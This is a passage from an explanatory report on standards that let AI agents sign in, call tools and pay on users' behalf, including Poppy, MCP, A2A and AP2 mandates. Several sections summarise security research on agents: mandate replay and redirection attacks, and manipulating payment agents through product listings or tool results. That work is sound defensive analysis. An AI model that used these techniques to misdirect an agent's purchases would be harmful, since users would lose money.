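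One advantage of this test is that a purchase that is lawful from a laptop wouldn't become potentially criminal when made from a data centre. The test is harder to apply, though, because the shop never sees the user's instruction. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence through litigation, but litigation is slow and expensive. The test also puts little weight on where the provider keeps passwords. A cloud provider that stores many users' logins is a bigger target for thieves than a browser on one laptop, so Amazon's security argument is stronger against such a provider, even when users requested every errand.

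### Rights to use an agent

The clearest right of this kind is in banking, where PSD2 entitles customers in the European Union to use licensed outside firms. A bank may deny a firm access only for justified, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. An agent provider would need a licence or a licensed partner to benefit.

Broader EU laws give users rights over their data, which is only part of what an agent needs. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 lets people obtain certain personal data and move it to another company. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give users and third parties they authorise continuous, real-time access to the data that users provide or generate there. An agent could use this access to read someone's order history, but the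 provision doesn't entitle it to place an order.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 could go further, because it lets ministers create schemes in which businesses share customers' data with authorised third parties, who can also act for the customer. The act doesn't create a general right to use an agent, so the traveller would benefit only if ministers set up a scheme that covered airlines or hotels.

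## How services open themselves to agents

Outside banking, few laws require a service to admit agents, but many services want to. An agent that rebooks a cancelled flight saves the airline a support call. For the agent to do this without imitating a person, the airline has to publish the address to connect to, how the agent's user signs in, what agents may do, and the format of requests and replies.

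A developer at the agent provider could read the airline's documentation and write a connection by hand, but this doesn't scale. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes the problem in online shopping, where developers had to connect every assistant to every shop separately. Ten assistants and 1,000 shops would need 10,000 connections. With one shared standard, each of the 1,010 parties builds its side once.

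### A visit under the Personal Agent Protocol

Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents to companies, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, with Meta on 6 October 2026. *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) counts four drafts in a month, and version 1.0 followed on 13 November. The project's website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* (Personal Agent Protocol), presents the protocol as a way for companies to choose levels of access between blocking an agent and letting it do everything its user can. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, but show reservations only after the user signs in and require the user's approval for a booking.

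To rebook the flight, the traveller's agent first requests `https://airline.example/.well-known/poppy.json`. Every company that uses Poppy puts its file at this address on its own domain, so the agent can find it even at an airline it has never dealt with. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR reproduces the start of the sample file for version 1.0 in PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026). In the same format, part of the airline's file might look like this (the names are invented):

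```json
{
  "protocol_version": "1.0",
  "organization": {
    "name": "Example Airline",
    "domain": "airline.example"
  },
  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "bookings:read": "See your trips and tickets",
      "bookings:write": "Change or cancel your trips",
      "poppy:browser-sign-in": "Let the agent use our website signed in"
    },
    "scope_hints": {
      "bookings:read": { "changes": "none", "personal_data": true },
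      "bookings:write": { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The rest of the file lists the airline's APIs and the address of its own agent, if it has one. The hints can help the traveller's agent decide when to ask before acting. But the airline writes them, and a careless airline could mark a non-refundable change as harmless.

The agent then opens a session without signing in. As a guest it can search for flights and ask what the airline offers after a cancellation. It needs the traveller's account only when it has to see or change the booking.

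At that point the agent sends the traveller to the airline's own page, where the traveller signs in through OAuth and chooses what to allow. If the traveller allows only `bookings:read`, the agent can find a suitable flight, but the traveller has to make the change. The October draft offered a choice between read-only and write access to the whole account. The sample for 1.0 divides permissions by subject, with a separate one for saved addresses. These permissions are still coarse, since the address permission covers both seeing and changing addresses, and none of the sample's order permissions corresponds to a €200 limit.

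A company can also let the agent sign in for the user with an email address and password. This resembles the old password sharing, but the company knows an agent is signing in and can give it fewer permissions.

One session then covers every way of reaching the airline. A short-lived token identifies the session in API calls and in conversations with the airline's agent. On the website, the traveller's agent uses a browser that proves which session it belongs to, and the airline sets a cookie that carries the traveller's permissions from page to page. The traveller's agent could therefore search through the API, pick a seat on the website and ask the airline's agent to waive the seat fee with one sign-in. The website may be the hardest part for the airline because its pages are designed for customers who may do anything the account allows. The software behind each button now has to check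 whether this agent is allowed to use it.

A session also links what the agent does before and after signing in. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reports that a guest's question and a later change to an order belong to the same visit. This saves the agent from repeating itself. But if the traveller's agent told the airline's agent before signing in that the traveller would pay up to €200, the airline could link that remark to the traveller's account before quoting a price.

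The session covers only the airline. The hotel has its own file, sign-in page and session, so Poppy doesn't prevent the €215 overspend either.

### What version 1.0 leaves out

PyTorchKR reports that signed approvals, payments tied to an approval, and push notifications are still on the roadmap. A signed approval would let the airline check that the traveller had agreed to this particular flight at this price. For now, the airline can either ask the traveller directly or trust the agent. Without push notifications, the only standard way for an agent to learn that the airline has cancelled the replacement flight too is to keep checking.

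Independent software gives some idea of how approvals could work. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes toolkits that Datalayer released three days after the first draft, with an extension for "operations". In this extension, a company proposes an action, the user approves that exact revision, the agent confirms, and the company carries it out at most once. If the airline revised its proposal from €140 to €160, the traveller's earlier approval wouldn't cover the new price. The at-most-once rule would also stop the agent from buying a second ticket because the first confirmation got lost. But Datalayer built these toolkits for draft 0.1, so they are little evidence of when 1.0 will have the same feature.

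Version 1.0 lets industries add their own functions without changing the core protocol. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, helped write an extension for commerce. Companies can also use the new version to give agents more guidance and collect feedback from them.

### Who uses Poppy

According to notices on Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page, Poppy is on for all users of Meta's Muse and all Shopify merchants. PyTorchKR adds that Muse looks for a Poppy file first on every site it visits, and that more than 100 companies are now helping develop the protocol as design partners. Shopify publishes the files automatically for its merchants.

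The three businesses that Sierra presented as live users are at different stages. Customers of Mercury, a financial technology company, can have an agent check balances, sort expenses and request transfers. Mercury says it sends money only after the request passes the account's own approval policy, a safeguard that doesn't depend on Poppy having signed approvals. Synchrony, a consumer finance company, is exploring how agents might help people find products and financing. *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026) also describes Synchrony's work as a test.

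Turkish Airlines comes closest to the rebooking example. An agent can look up fares and flight status, and open a booking using the booking reference and the passenger's surname. It can also look for business-class upgrades for members of the airline's loyalty scheme, who approve an upgrade before payment. But the airline is still working on letting customers complete a purchase without leaving the conversation.

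The published Poppy files also lag behind the announcement. On 17 November PyTorchKR checked a small sample, three Shopify shops and Mercury, and all four files followed draft 0.4. Versions 0.4 and 1.0 are incompatible under the specification, so an agent that supports only 1.0 couldn't use any of them. This may not last long, since Shopify can update its shops centrally. In the meantime, an agent provider can support both versions.

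### The Model Context Protocol

Poppy gets an agent through the door but leaves the format of the airline's API to other standards, such as MCP.

An airline that uses MCP runs a server, which sends the agent a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a precise list of inputs. A tool called `change_flight`, for example, might require a booking reference and a flight number. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the agent's software sends the call. The airline's server makes the change and returns the result. The server can also offer data for the model to read, such as fare conditions. Because the agent receives the list of tools when it connects, its provider doesn't have to write code for each tool.

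API Evangelist describes the online shop of Poppi (a drinks brand unrelated to Poppy), which runs on Shopify. The shop's MCP server offers 13 tools for the catalogue, cart, checkout and orders, and an agent can connect to it anonymously.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, but the June 2025 version sets out a procedure for servers that require it. The server rejects the agent's first request and directs the agent to a file naming a login server. The user grants access there through OAuth, and the agent asks for a token that works only at this MCP server. The MCP server must reject tokens meant for anyone else, and it may not pass the agent's token on to another service. Without these rules, a dishonest tool server could collect a traveller's token and use it at the airline. The November 2025 version also lets an agent use a web address as its client identifier, with a description of the agent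 published there. A login server that accepts such identifiers can work with an agent that nobody has registered in advance, which removes one of Hardt's objections to OAuth.

The July 2026 version of MCP still builds on OAuth. Shortly before its release, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) wrote that this version would remove sessions and instead send the agent software's identity and capabilities with every request. Any of the airline's machines can then answer any call, because none needs a record of earlier calls. Poppy uses a session to link the requests in a visit, but it can still work with MCP because its session token can accompany separate calls. The protection against theft is different in MCP, however. Datalayer's toolkits tie Poppy tokens to a cryptographic key everywhere except in MCP, where they use a bearer token limited to one server's address.

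A related proposal, WebMCP, puts the tools in the web page, where an agent in the user's browser can call them instead of guessing which button to click. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that agents can use WebMCP to update a Shopify checkout and, once the buyer confirms, place the order. Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) proposes changes to WebMCP based on problems the company had deploying it.

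### Agent2Agent

MCP works well when the agent has a specific task to carry out. It's less useful if the traveller's agent needs to ask whether the airline will waive a fee, since the airline may have no tool for that. A2A lets agents communicate with each other. Google released it in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, according to Turing Post, to connect agents built by different companies.

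An agent that accepts A2A messages publishes an "agent card" with its address, a description of its skills and the login methods it accepts. The traveller's agent reads the airline's card and sends a message. The airline's agent can answer at once or open a task with a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed". If the only free seat is on a flight the next morning, the airline's agent can set the task to "input required" and ask whether an overnight stay is acceptable. The traveller's agent checks with the traveller and replies, and the same task continues. A task can run for hours, so it suits a compensation claim better than a single tool call.

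Neither agent has to reveal its model, tools or reasoning to the other. The airline's agent might use MCP internally to change the booking, and the traveller's agent would see only the outcome. This privacy has a drawback for the traveller, because the price can be harder to check. With a direct MCP call, the agent provider's software can compare the price in the reply with the €200 limit. In a conversation, unless both sides include structured data, the agent may have to work out from the text whether €140 is the total or excludes the seat fee.

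A2A also leaves the user's consent to other systems. The card can specify that the airline's agent requires an OAuth token, but the traveller's agent has to get that token outside the protocol. Poppy handles both consent and conversation, with its own format for conversations inside the signed-in session. Both sides also declare whether a person or an AI is speaking, so the airline knows when the traveller has taken over.

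### Standards that combine and standards that compete

poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison by an independent tracker, argues that Poppy answers a question the others leave open, namely whether the customer has allowed this agent to act on this account, and how far. That's a little generous to Poppy, because an MCP server with an OAuth login asks the user for permission too. What Poppy adds is one grant that also covers the website and the company's agent.

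| Standard | Job | Main backers |
|---|---|---|
| Poppy | Sign-in and permission across one company's website, APIs and agent | Sierra and Meta |
| PACT | Identity and customer authority between agents | Decagon and Instinct |
| MCP | Calls to tools and data | Anthropic at first, now the AAIF |
| A2A | Conversations and tasks between agents | Google at first, now the Linux Foundation |
| TAP | Proof of an agent's identity | Visa and Cloudflare |
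| UCP | Shopping, from finding a product to after-sales service | Google, Shopify and retailers |
| ACP | Checkout and payment inside an agent | OpenAI and Stripe |

Several of these already work together. A Shopify shop can use Poppy for sign-in, UCP to describe the purchase and MCP to carry the calls. PACT (Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol) comes closest to being a direct rival to Poppy. Its backers launched it on the same day as Poppy to solve the same consent problem. Even so, Instinct was a launch partner of Poppy, and poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) lists Decagon in its working group. Dina also calls Visa's TAP a rival to Poppy, but Stripe and Shopify support both protocols, and Visa became a Poppy design partner three days after Poppy launched. An airline might use TAP to recognise the agent and Poppy to find out what the traveller allows.

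Companies that join every standard are hedging, which takes them little effort. Smaller services face a heavier burden, because each standard tends to add its own file. Poppi's shop publishes a UCP profile at `/.well-known/ucp` and a file called `llms.txt`, besides its MCP server. Poppy adds `poppy.json`, and A2A adds its agent card. The Agent Web Protocol proposes an `agent.json` file that lists the other protocols a site supports, so an agent can find them all in one request. This would help if everyone adopted it, but until then agents have one more file to check.

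There are many more proposals. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* surveys overlapping work on discovery, identity and commerce, including individual Internet-Drafts. One of these, Baur's *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (2026), has the same initials as the Personal Agent Protocol. Backing from a large company doesn't guarantee use. Rijo's September article reported that only 26 sites had adopted Google's UCP, although platforms such as Shopify can change such a count quickly.

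### Who controls the standards

MCP and A2A each began inside a single company, but neutral organisations now run them. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, runs A2A, and the AAIF, which is part of the foundation, runs MCP. Sierra and Meta still lead Poppy. Poppy's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone implement the protocol or publish a modified version, but it doesn't give a small hotel any say in version 2.0. If the next version is also incompatible with the last, everyone who built on the old one will have to update or lose contact with newer agents.

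Both leaders have products to sell. Meta makes a personal agent, and Sierra makes company agents, which Poppy offers as one way of doing business with a company. This doesn't make the design bad. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) prefers one open standard to a dozen private ones. He expects the money to be made around the protocol, by whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions or sees the sessions. He argues that most customers will accept the recommended defaults, so these will in effect become the standard.

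Poppy's design partly addresses the worry about discovery, since each company publishes its file on its own domain and no central directory can charge for a listing. The worry about sessions seems better founded. An airline sees only the visits it receives, but Meta can see a Muse user's errands at every company, and a supplier of company agents could see conversations at many of its clients. Neely thinks a company in either position could learn patterns of demand that no single business can see, and use them for advertising or to charge different customers different prices.

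OpenAI joined Poppy as a design partner on 9 October (Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor also sits on OpenAI's board), but when poppy.md checked two days later, Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not among the named partners. Anthropic had created MCP, Google had created A2A, and Amazon had blocked Muse. Poppy can help only if the service is willing to deal with the agent and the agent looks for the service's Poppy file.

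The airline's safest investment is probably an API with narrow permissions and an OAuth login, because most of these standards can work with one. A small hotel is unlikely to build even that. Its best chance is for its booking software provider to publish the files for all customers at once, as Shopify did. Until then, the traveller's agent will have to use the hotel's web page.

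## How agents pay

An agent can pay on the hotel's web page by typing a card number into the form. If the payment goes through, the hotel and the bank may not know that an agent made it, and they can't see what the traveller approved. Technology and card companies are building ways to send that information along with a payment. These methods have seen little use so far, because agents still complete a tiny share of online purchases.

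### Why card payments expect a person

When someone buys online, they see the total, enter a card number and click "pay", and the bank that issued the card may ask them to confirm in its app. The click and the confirmation are evidence that the cardholder wanted the purchase. An agent's click is weaker evidence. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the agent may have misread the request or invented a detail of the product, and that an ordinary payment doesn't show what authority the user gave the agent.

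When an agent books a flight, each business involved needs different information. The airline needs to know that the traveller wants this flight at this price. The bank needs to know that its customer approved the amount and the recipient. It also has to distinguish the customer's agent from a thief, since both may pay from an unfamiliar computer. The card network needs a common format for passing this evidence between the airline and the bank, including a signal that an agent took part.

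Card companies don't yet routinely check what a consumer has authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the body that manages technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. The framework would let everyone involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised. One-time card numbers, such as those Muse uses, hide the real number from the shop but don't show what the consumer authorised.

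### What the user signs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google published version 0.1 in September 2025 and version 0.2, the current one, in April 2026. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the company has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, so that no single platform controls it.

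A purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the traveller is buying and goes to the airline. The payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card. It goes to the company that holds the traveller's cards, such as a digital wallet, to the airline's payment processor, and sometimes to the card network. The wallet therefore doesn't need to learn which flight the traveller chose, and the agent never has to see the card number.

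AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent drafts the mandates but can't approve them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reserves approval for a "trusted surface", a screen that must not use a language model. Ordinary program code must also do all the checking.

Either the user or the agent provider can sign a mandate. A traveller whose bank has put a digital credential on their phone can sign with that. Otherwise, the provider can sign with its own key after the traveller approves the purchase in the provider's app. This is simpler for the traveller, but the airline and the wallet then have to trust that the provider asked for the traveller's approval and kept the key away from the agent.

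### Rebooking with the traveller present

Suppose the traveller is at hand while the agent changes the flight:

1. The agent picks a flight, and the airline sends back a signed checkout with the flight, the €140 charge and the conditions.
2. The agent chooses a card from the traveller's wallet and drafts the two mandates.
3. The approval screen shows the purchase. The traveller confirms with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates.
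4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline, which compares the mandate with its current checkout.
6. The airline's payment processor checks the payment mandate and takes the payment.
7. The airline returns a checkout receipt with an order number, and the processor returns a payment receipt.

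A hash links the documents. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different value. Both mandates contain the SHA-256 hash of the airline's signed checkout, called `checkout_hash` in one and `transaction_id` in the other. If the airline raised the price to €160 after the traveller approved €140, the new checkout would have a different hash and the mandates would no longer match it. For the same reason, a thief who stole the payment mandate couldn't use it for another purchase.

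The wallet receives the hash but not the checkout. If the airline's signature were always the same for the same purchase, a wallet company could request likely purchases from the airline and compare their hashes with the one it received to work out what the user bought. AP2 therefore requires a signature method with a random component.

Each receipt records success or an error and contains the hash of the mandate it is for. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the traveller approved and what each business accepted. AP2 leaves others to decide how to handle disputes and how long these records must be kept.

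The hotel's €75 fee then needs its own checkout, mandates and approval. AP2 has no check that adds the fee to the €140, so only the traveller can catch the overspend.

### Rebooking with the traveller absent

If the traveller is about to board another plane, they can sign "open" mandates, which set limits instead of naming a finished purchase. Later, the agent signs "closed" mandates for each purchase with its own key and presents both kinds. The open payment mandate might look like this (the names are invented and the long values shortened):

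```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "airline-1", "name": "Example Airline" },
        { "id": "hotel-1", "name": "Example Hotel" }
      ] },
    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
      "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 2 },
    { "type": "payment.budget", "max": 200.00, "currency": "EUR" },
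    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
                    "x": "k2Vt...", "y": "9sLm..." } },
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796479200
}
```

The mandate allows two payments, to the airline and the hotel, within four hours. The entry `payment.reference` links it to the open checkout mandate, and `cnf` contains the agent's public key, so nobody else can use the mandate. Even a sub-agent can't use it, because version 0.2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another.

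The budget check finally prevents the overspend. Whoever runs it must add each new payment to the earlier ones. The wallet accepts the €140 flight payment because it is under the €200 budget, but rejects the hotel's €75 fee because it would bring the total to €215. The agent gets an error receipt and can look for a cheaper option or ask the traveller to approve the extra €15, but it has already changed the flight.

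This works only if one wallet handles both payments, which the traveller can ensure by allowing only one card. The wallet also has to stop simultaneous requests from drawing on the same unspent money. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, proposes setting the money aside before issuing a single-use credential for one exact transaction.

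AP2 has another limit, `payment.amount_range`, which applies to each payment separately. An agent that used it instead of the budget would turn the €200 total into €200 per booking. The units are also easy to confuse. The amount range is in cents, so AP2's sample mandate for a $199 pair of trainers has a maximum of 20000, while the sample budget is written as 1000.00.

Limits on the purchase itself are less developed. Version 0.2 lets the traveller restrict the merchants and the items, but has no rule for a latest arrival time. Companies can define new rules, but a business must refuse any mandate with a rule it doesn't recognise. The agent also has to list acceptable items by their identifiers, so it would need to find suitable flights before the traveller leaves. If the mandate requires both a flight change and a hotel change, every checkout has to contain both, which neither business can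 provide. The agent could list the two changes as alternatives, but the mandate would then also allow two flight changes and no hotel change.

A merchant that can't tell whether a purchase fits the limits can ask for the user to come back and approve it. This may happen often for an errand as open-ended as the rebooking.

### The other payment schemes

AP2 doesn't cover searching for products, filling a basket or identifying the calling agent. Other schemes do those jobs, and the airline could use several at once.

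| Scheme | Job | What the airline learns |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 (Google, now the FIDO Alliance) | Records what the user has authorised | Whether the traveller approved this purchase, or limits that cover it |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, ACP (OpenAI and Stripe) | Links a chatbot to a merchant's checkout | What the chatbot's user is buying, and a token to charge |
| Universal Commerce Protocol, UCP (Google and retailers) | Handles the whole purchase, from search to after-sales service | What is in the basket, with AP2 mandates if both sides use them |
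| Trusted Agent Protocol, TAP (Visa) | Identifies shopping agents | Which agent is visiting |
| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard) | Turns the user's consent into evidence that others can check | What proof of consent exists |

ACP and UCP overlap the most. OpenAI and Stripe published ACP on 29 September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online guide to agent payments, describes ACP as connecting a chatbot directly to a shop's checkout and to one payment system, Stripe's. Google introduced UCP in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Even where a platform supports UCP, agents don't get access automatically. Manil Uppal, a developer of shopping tools quoted by PPC Land, says an agent needs approval from Shopify and then from each merchant, which favours the largest agent providers.

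UCP messages have defined fields for AP2's mandates. According to the UCP documentation, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. The checkout mandate contains the merchant's signature, so whoever signs the mandate also signs the merchant's terms, and neither side can later replace them.

As for TAP, Dina reports that Visa connected its system to ChatGPT in June 2026 so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants. That is the number of merchants agents could in principle pay, and agents have made far fewer purchases than that.

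Mastercard, which registers agents much as Visa does, has contributed Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of it. The two overlap, because an AP2 mandate is also signed evidence of consent. Merging them may be easier now that the Alliance has both and, it says, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group.

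PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore-based payments company Ant International are already working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

### A mandate used twice

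An agent that retries after a lost confirmation could use the same mandate twice, and the traveller would pay €280 for one flight change. A thief could also copy a mandate from a software log and resend it, or send it to another merchant that uses the same payment processor.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) found that the version of AP2 available in February protected a mandate's contents and expiry date but didn't require anyone to check whether the mandate had already been used. They built a verifier that sits between agents and merchants and adds two checks.

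Each mandate contains a number that the verifier accepts once. The verifier looks the number up and records it in a single operation, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass. It can delete the number after 60 seconds, because by then it would reject the mandate as too old. The other check binds the mandate to its context. The signed mandate contains a hash,

H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

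where ‖ means joining the values together. The verifier calculates H again from the request it receives. If someone sends the airline's mandate to a hotel, the merchant is different and the hashes don't match.

In simulations, the new verifier stopped every attack without rejecting any valid payment, while a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none. Both new checks were necessary, since the single-use number alone stopped only repeats at the same merchant and the context check alone stopped only mandates sent elsewhere. The perfect score is unsurprising because Lan and colleagues tested the attacks that these checks rule out by design, against a comparison system that had neither check.

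The time and memory measurements are more informative. At 10,000 payments a second, verification took an average of about 3.8 milliseconds. Checking the signature, which any verifier has to do, took about 2.5 milliseconds of that, and the additions took only 1.2. The list of used numbers took up about 12 megabytes in a test that lasted just ten seconds. In continuous use at that rate, a list that keeps numbers for 60 seconds would need roughly 72 megabytes, which is still very little for a payment company.

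Version 0.2 of AP2 partly addresses this. Every closed payment mandate now identifies its recipient and its checkout. Unless the user has allowed repeated payments, the agent's software must not sign a second mandate under the same open one until a receipt shows that the first failed. Wallets, networks and payment processors may reject duplicates, but the security rules don't require them to, so protection depends first on the agent provider's own code. Lan and colleagues put the check on the receiving side, which is safer for the bank and the merchant because they don't have to trust every provider to write that code correctly.

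### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

Single-use mandates don't stop an agent from making one wrong purchase. Suppose the traveller has a meeting at noon, and the agent's list of acceptable flights includes one that lands at six in the evening. The traveller approves the list without noticing, and the agent books the late flight for €120. The signatures are valid, the hashes match and the price is under the limit, so the booking passes the airline's and the wallet's checks.

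Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't prevent this, whether the cause is a mistake or somebody manipulating the agent. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, reach a similar conclusion about version 0.2, whose signatures protect a transaction from the moment of signing but don't protect the product listings, tool results and messages that the agent read beforehand. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of the five ways they expect companies to deploy AP2. They then demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system they had built because they could find no complete public deployment to examine.

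According to AP2, the limits bound the damage even if the agent chooses badly. They do cap the financial loss, but the traveller could lose €120 and also miss the meeting. Approving the final purchase protects the traveller better if the screen shows the arrival time and the traveller reads it. But the traveller then has to be available, which removes much of the convenience of an agent that shops alone.

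### What agents bought in 2026

Published figures for "AI shopping" mix purchases that agents completed with purchases that people made after asking an AI for advice. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reports that most shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150.

Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse uses, recorded $20 million in orders by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025. On that comparison, agents accounted for about $1 in every $2,000, or less if Stripe's total has grown since.

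*Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud prevention company Forter, reports 197 times as many completed agent orders across Forter's network of online shops as in the 2025 peak season. This is compatible with Manic's figure if agents started from a very small share of orders. If agent orders in Manic's data grew at the same rate, and total orders stayed level, agents would have placed about one order in 1.2 million the year before. Forter also found 16 times as many agent orders as in the first week of September, just before Meta launched Muse. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, so agents' share of spending is probably higher than their share of orders.

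The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) says that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI, and that sales grew 69% faster at brands with their own AI shopping agents than at traditional retailers. The agents may not have caused the faster growth, since brands that adopt such tools early may differ from traditional retailers in other ways.

Distrust explains some of the gap between asking AI for shopping advice and buying through it. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Yet 23% is more than a thousand times the share of orders that agents placed, so most people who trust agents must still rarely buy through them. Some may enjoy shopping, and many have probably never tried an agent. Ernie Tedeschi, who heads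 economic research at Stripe, said the technology was three months old and its users seem to be coming back.

The low sales matter to Meta, which hopes fees on purchases will help pay for Muse. A 5% fee on every agent order that Stripe recorded that weekend would have brought in $1 million.

Most of these orders also did not use the new standards. Forter found that only 20% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday went through any commerce protocol.

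## Acting on blockchains and other decentralised protocols

A card payment passes through banks and a card network, any of which can refuse it, and the customer can often dispute it afterwards. A blockchain replaces these companies with a shared record of accounts and transactions that many independently run computers keep in agreement. Each ordinary account has a private key, and whoever can sign with that key can spend everything in the account. The network checks the signature and the balance, but not whether a person or an agent signed, or whether the owner approved the transaction.

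Blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts. A decentralised exchange, for example, is a smart contract that swaps one token for another at a price it calculates from a formula. The exchange's website can block agents, but an agent can call the contract directly. Unless the contract's developers built in a way to exclude users, nobody can block the agent there, so Amazon's dispute with Perplexity has no real equivalent here.

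Nobody can reverse most confirmed transactions. If an agent sends money to the wrong address, the user depends on the recipient to return it. Some tokens have an issuer that can intervene. Circle, for example, issues USDC, a stablecoin that it promises to exchange for one US dollar. It can freeze the USDC in any account, but this doesn't return the money to the user.

### Smart accounts and session keys

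Giving an agent the private key to an ordinary account is like sharing a password that the owner can never change. If the key leaks, the owner has to move the money to a new account before somebody else takes it.

A smart account uses code to enforce spending rules. Under ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard, the user or agent signs a request and sends it to a "bundler", which submits it to the blockchain, where the account's code accepts or rejects it. EIP-7702, which came with Ethereum's Pectra upgrade in May 2025, lets an ordinary account use a smart contract's code without changing its own address. According to Uniswap's *Delegation*, an account can use only one such contract at a time on each chain. The original private key still has full control of the account, so the spending rules restrict an agent only if it doesn't have that key.

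The agent can instead use a session key, a temporary key that the account accepts only within set limits. Two proposals from May 2024 would standardise how agents get and use such permissions. In Ethereum's *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), an application asks the user's wallet for a permission, which the user approves or refuses on the wallet's screen. The wallet may raise or lower the amount first if the application allows it.

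Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, by McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), covers what happens after a user grants a permission, and lists AI agents among its intended uses. The agent sends the permission and the requested action to a contract called a delegation manager. If the permission is valid, the manager has the user's account carry out the action.

Both proposals were still drafts in April 2026, but wallets already use these ideas. MetaMask's *Get granted permissions* describes permissions based on ERC-7715 in the company's browser wallet. Eco, a crypto company, reports that Coinbase released a version in 2024 and that the format of requests still varies between wallets. ERC-7715 itself defines only one rule, an expiry time, so the wallet or further standards must provide any others, such as a daily cap or a limit to one exchange. MetaMask's *Delegation* calls the programs that apply such limits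 "caveat enforcers", and gives the example of Alice letting Bob spend up to 100 of her USDC.

### A key limited to $100 a day

Suppose a user wants an agent to trade on one decentralised exchange for three days, spending at most $100 of USDC a day. The agent gets a separate session account that holds no tokens, as in MetaMask's examples, so anyone who steals its key gets only the permission. Whenever the agent tries to trade, the code runs checks like these (simplified, with invented names):

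```
require signer == AGENT_SESSION_KEY
require not revoked
require START <= now and now < START + 259200    // three days, in seconds
require contract == EXCHANGE and action == SWAP
require token_spent == USDC
require recipient == USER_ACCOUNT

day = floor((now - START) / 86400)               // 0, 1 or 2
require spent[day] + amount <= 100
spent[day] = spent[day] + amount
execute the swap
```

`day` can take only three values, and the agent can spend at most $100 for each, so it can spend at most $300 in total. This limit holds even if someone steals the session key or manipulates the agent. Two simultaneous requests can't both use the same unspent $100, because the blockchain processes them one after the other.

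The bound depends on details that a wallet could easily get wrong. If the code counted calendar days, a key issued at noon on Monday and valid until noon on Thursday would cover parts of four days, and the agent could spend $400. Without the line about USDC, the cap would be 100 units of any token, and 100 ether is worth far more than $100. If the user's account pays network fees, the limit doesn't cover them. Exchanges also usually need permission to withdraw the tokens they swap. If the account grants an unlimited permission and the exchange's contract has a flaw, an attacker could take all the USDC in the account without using the session key.

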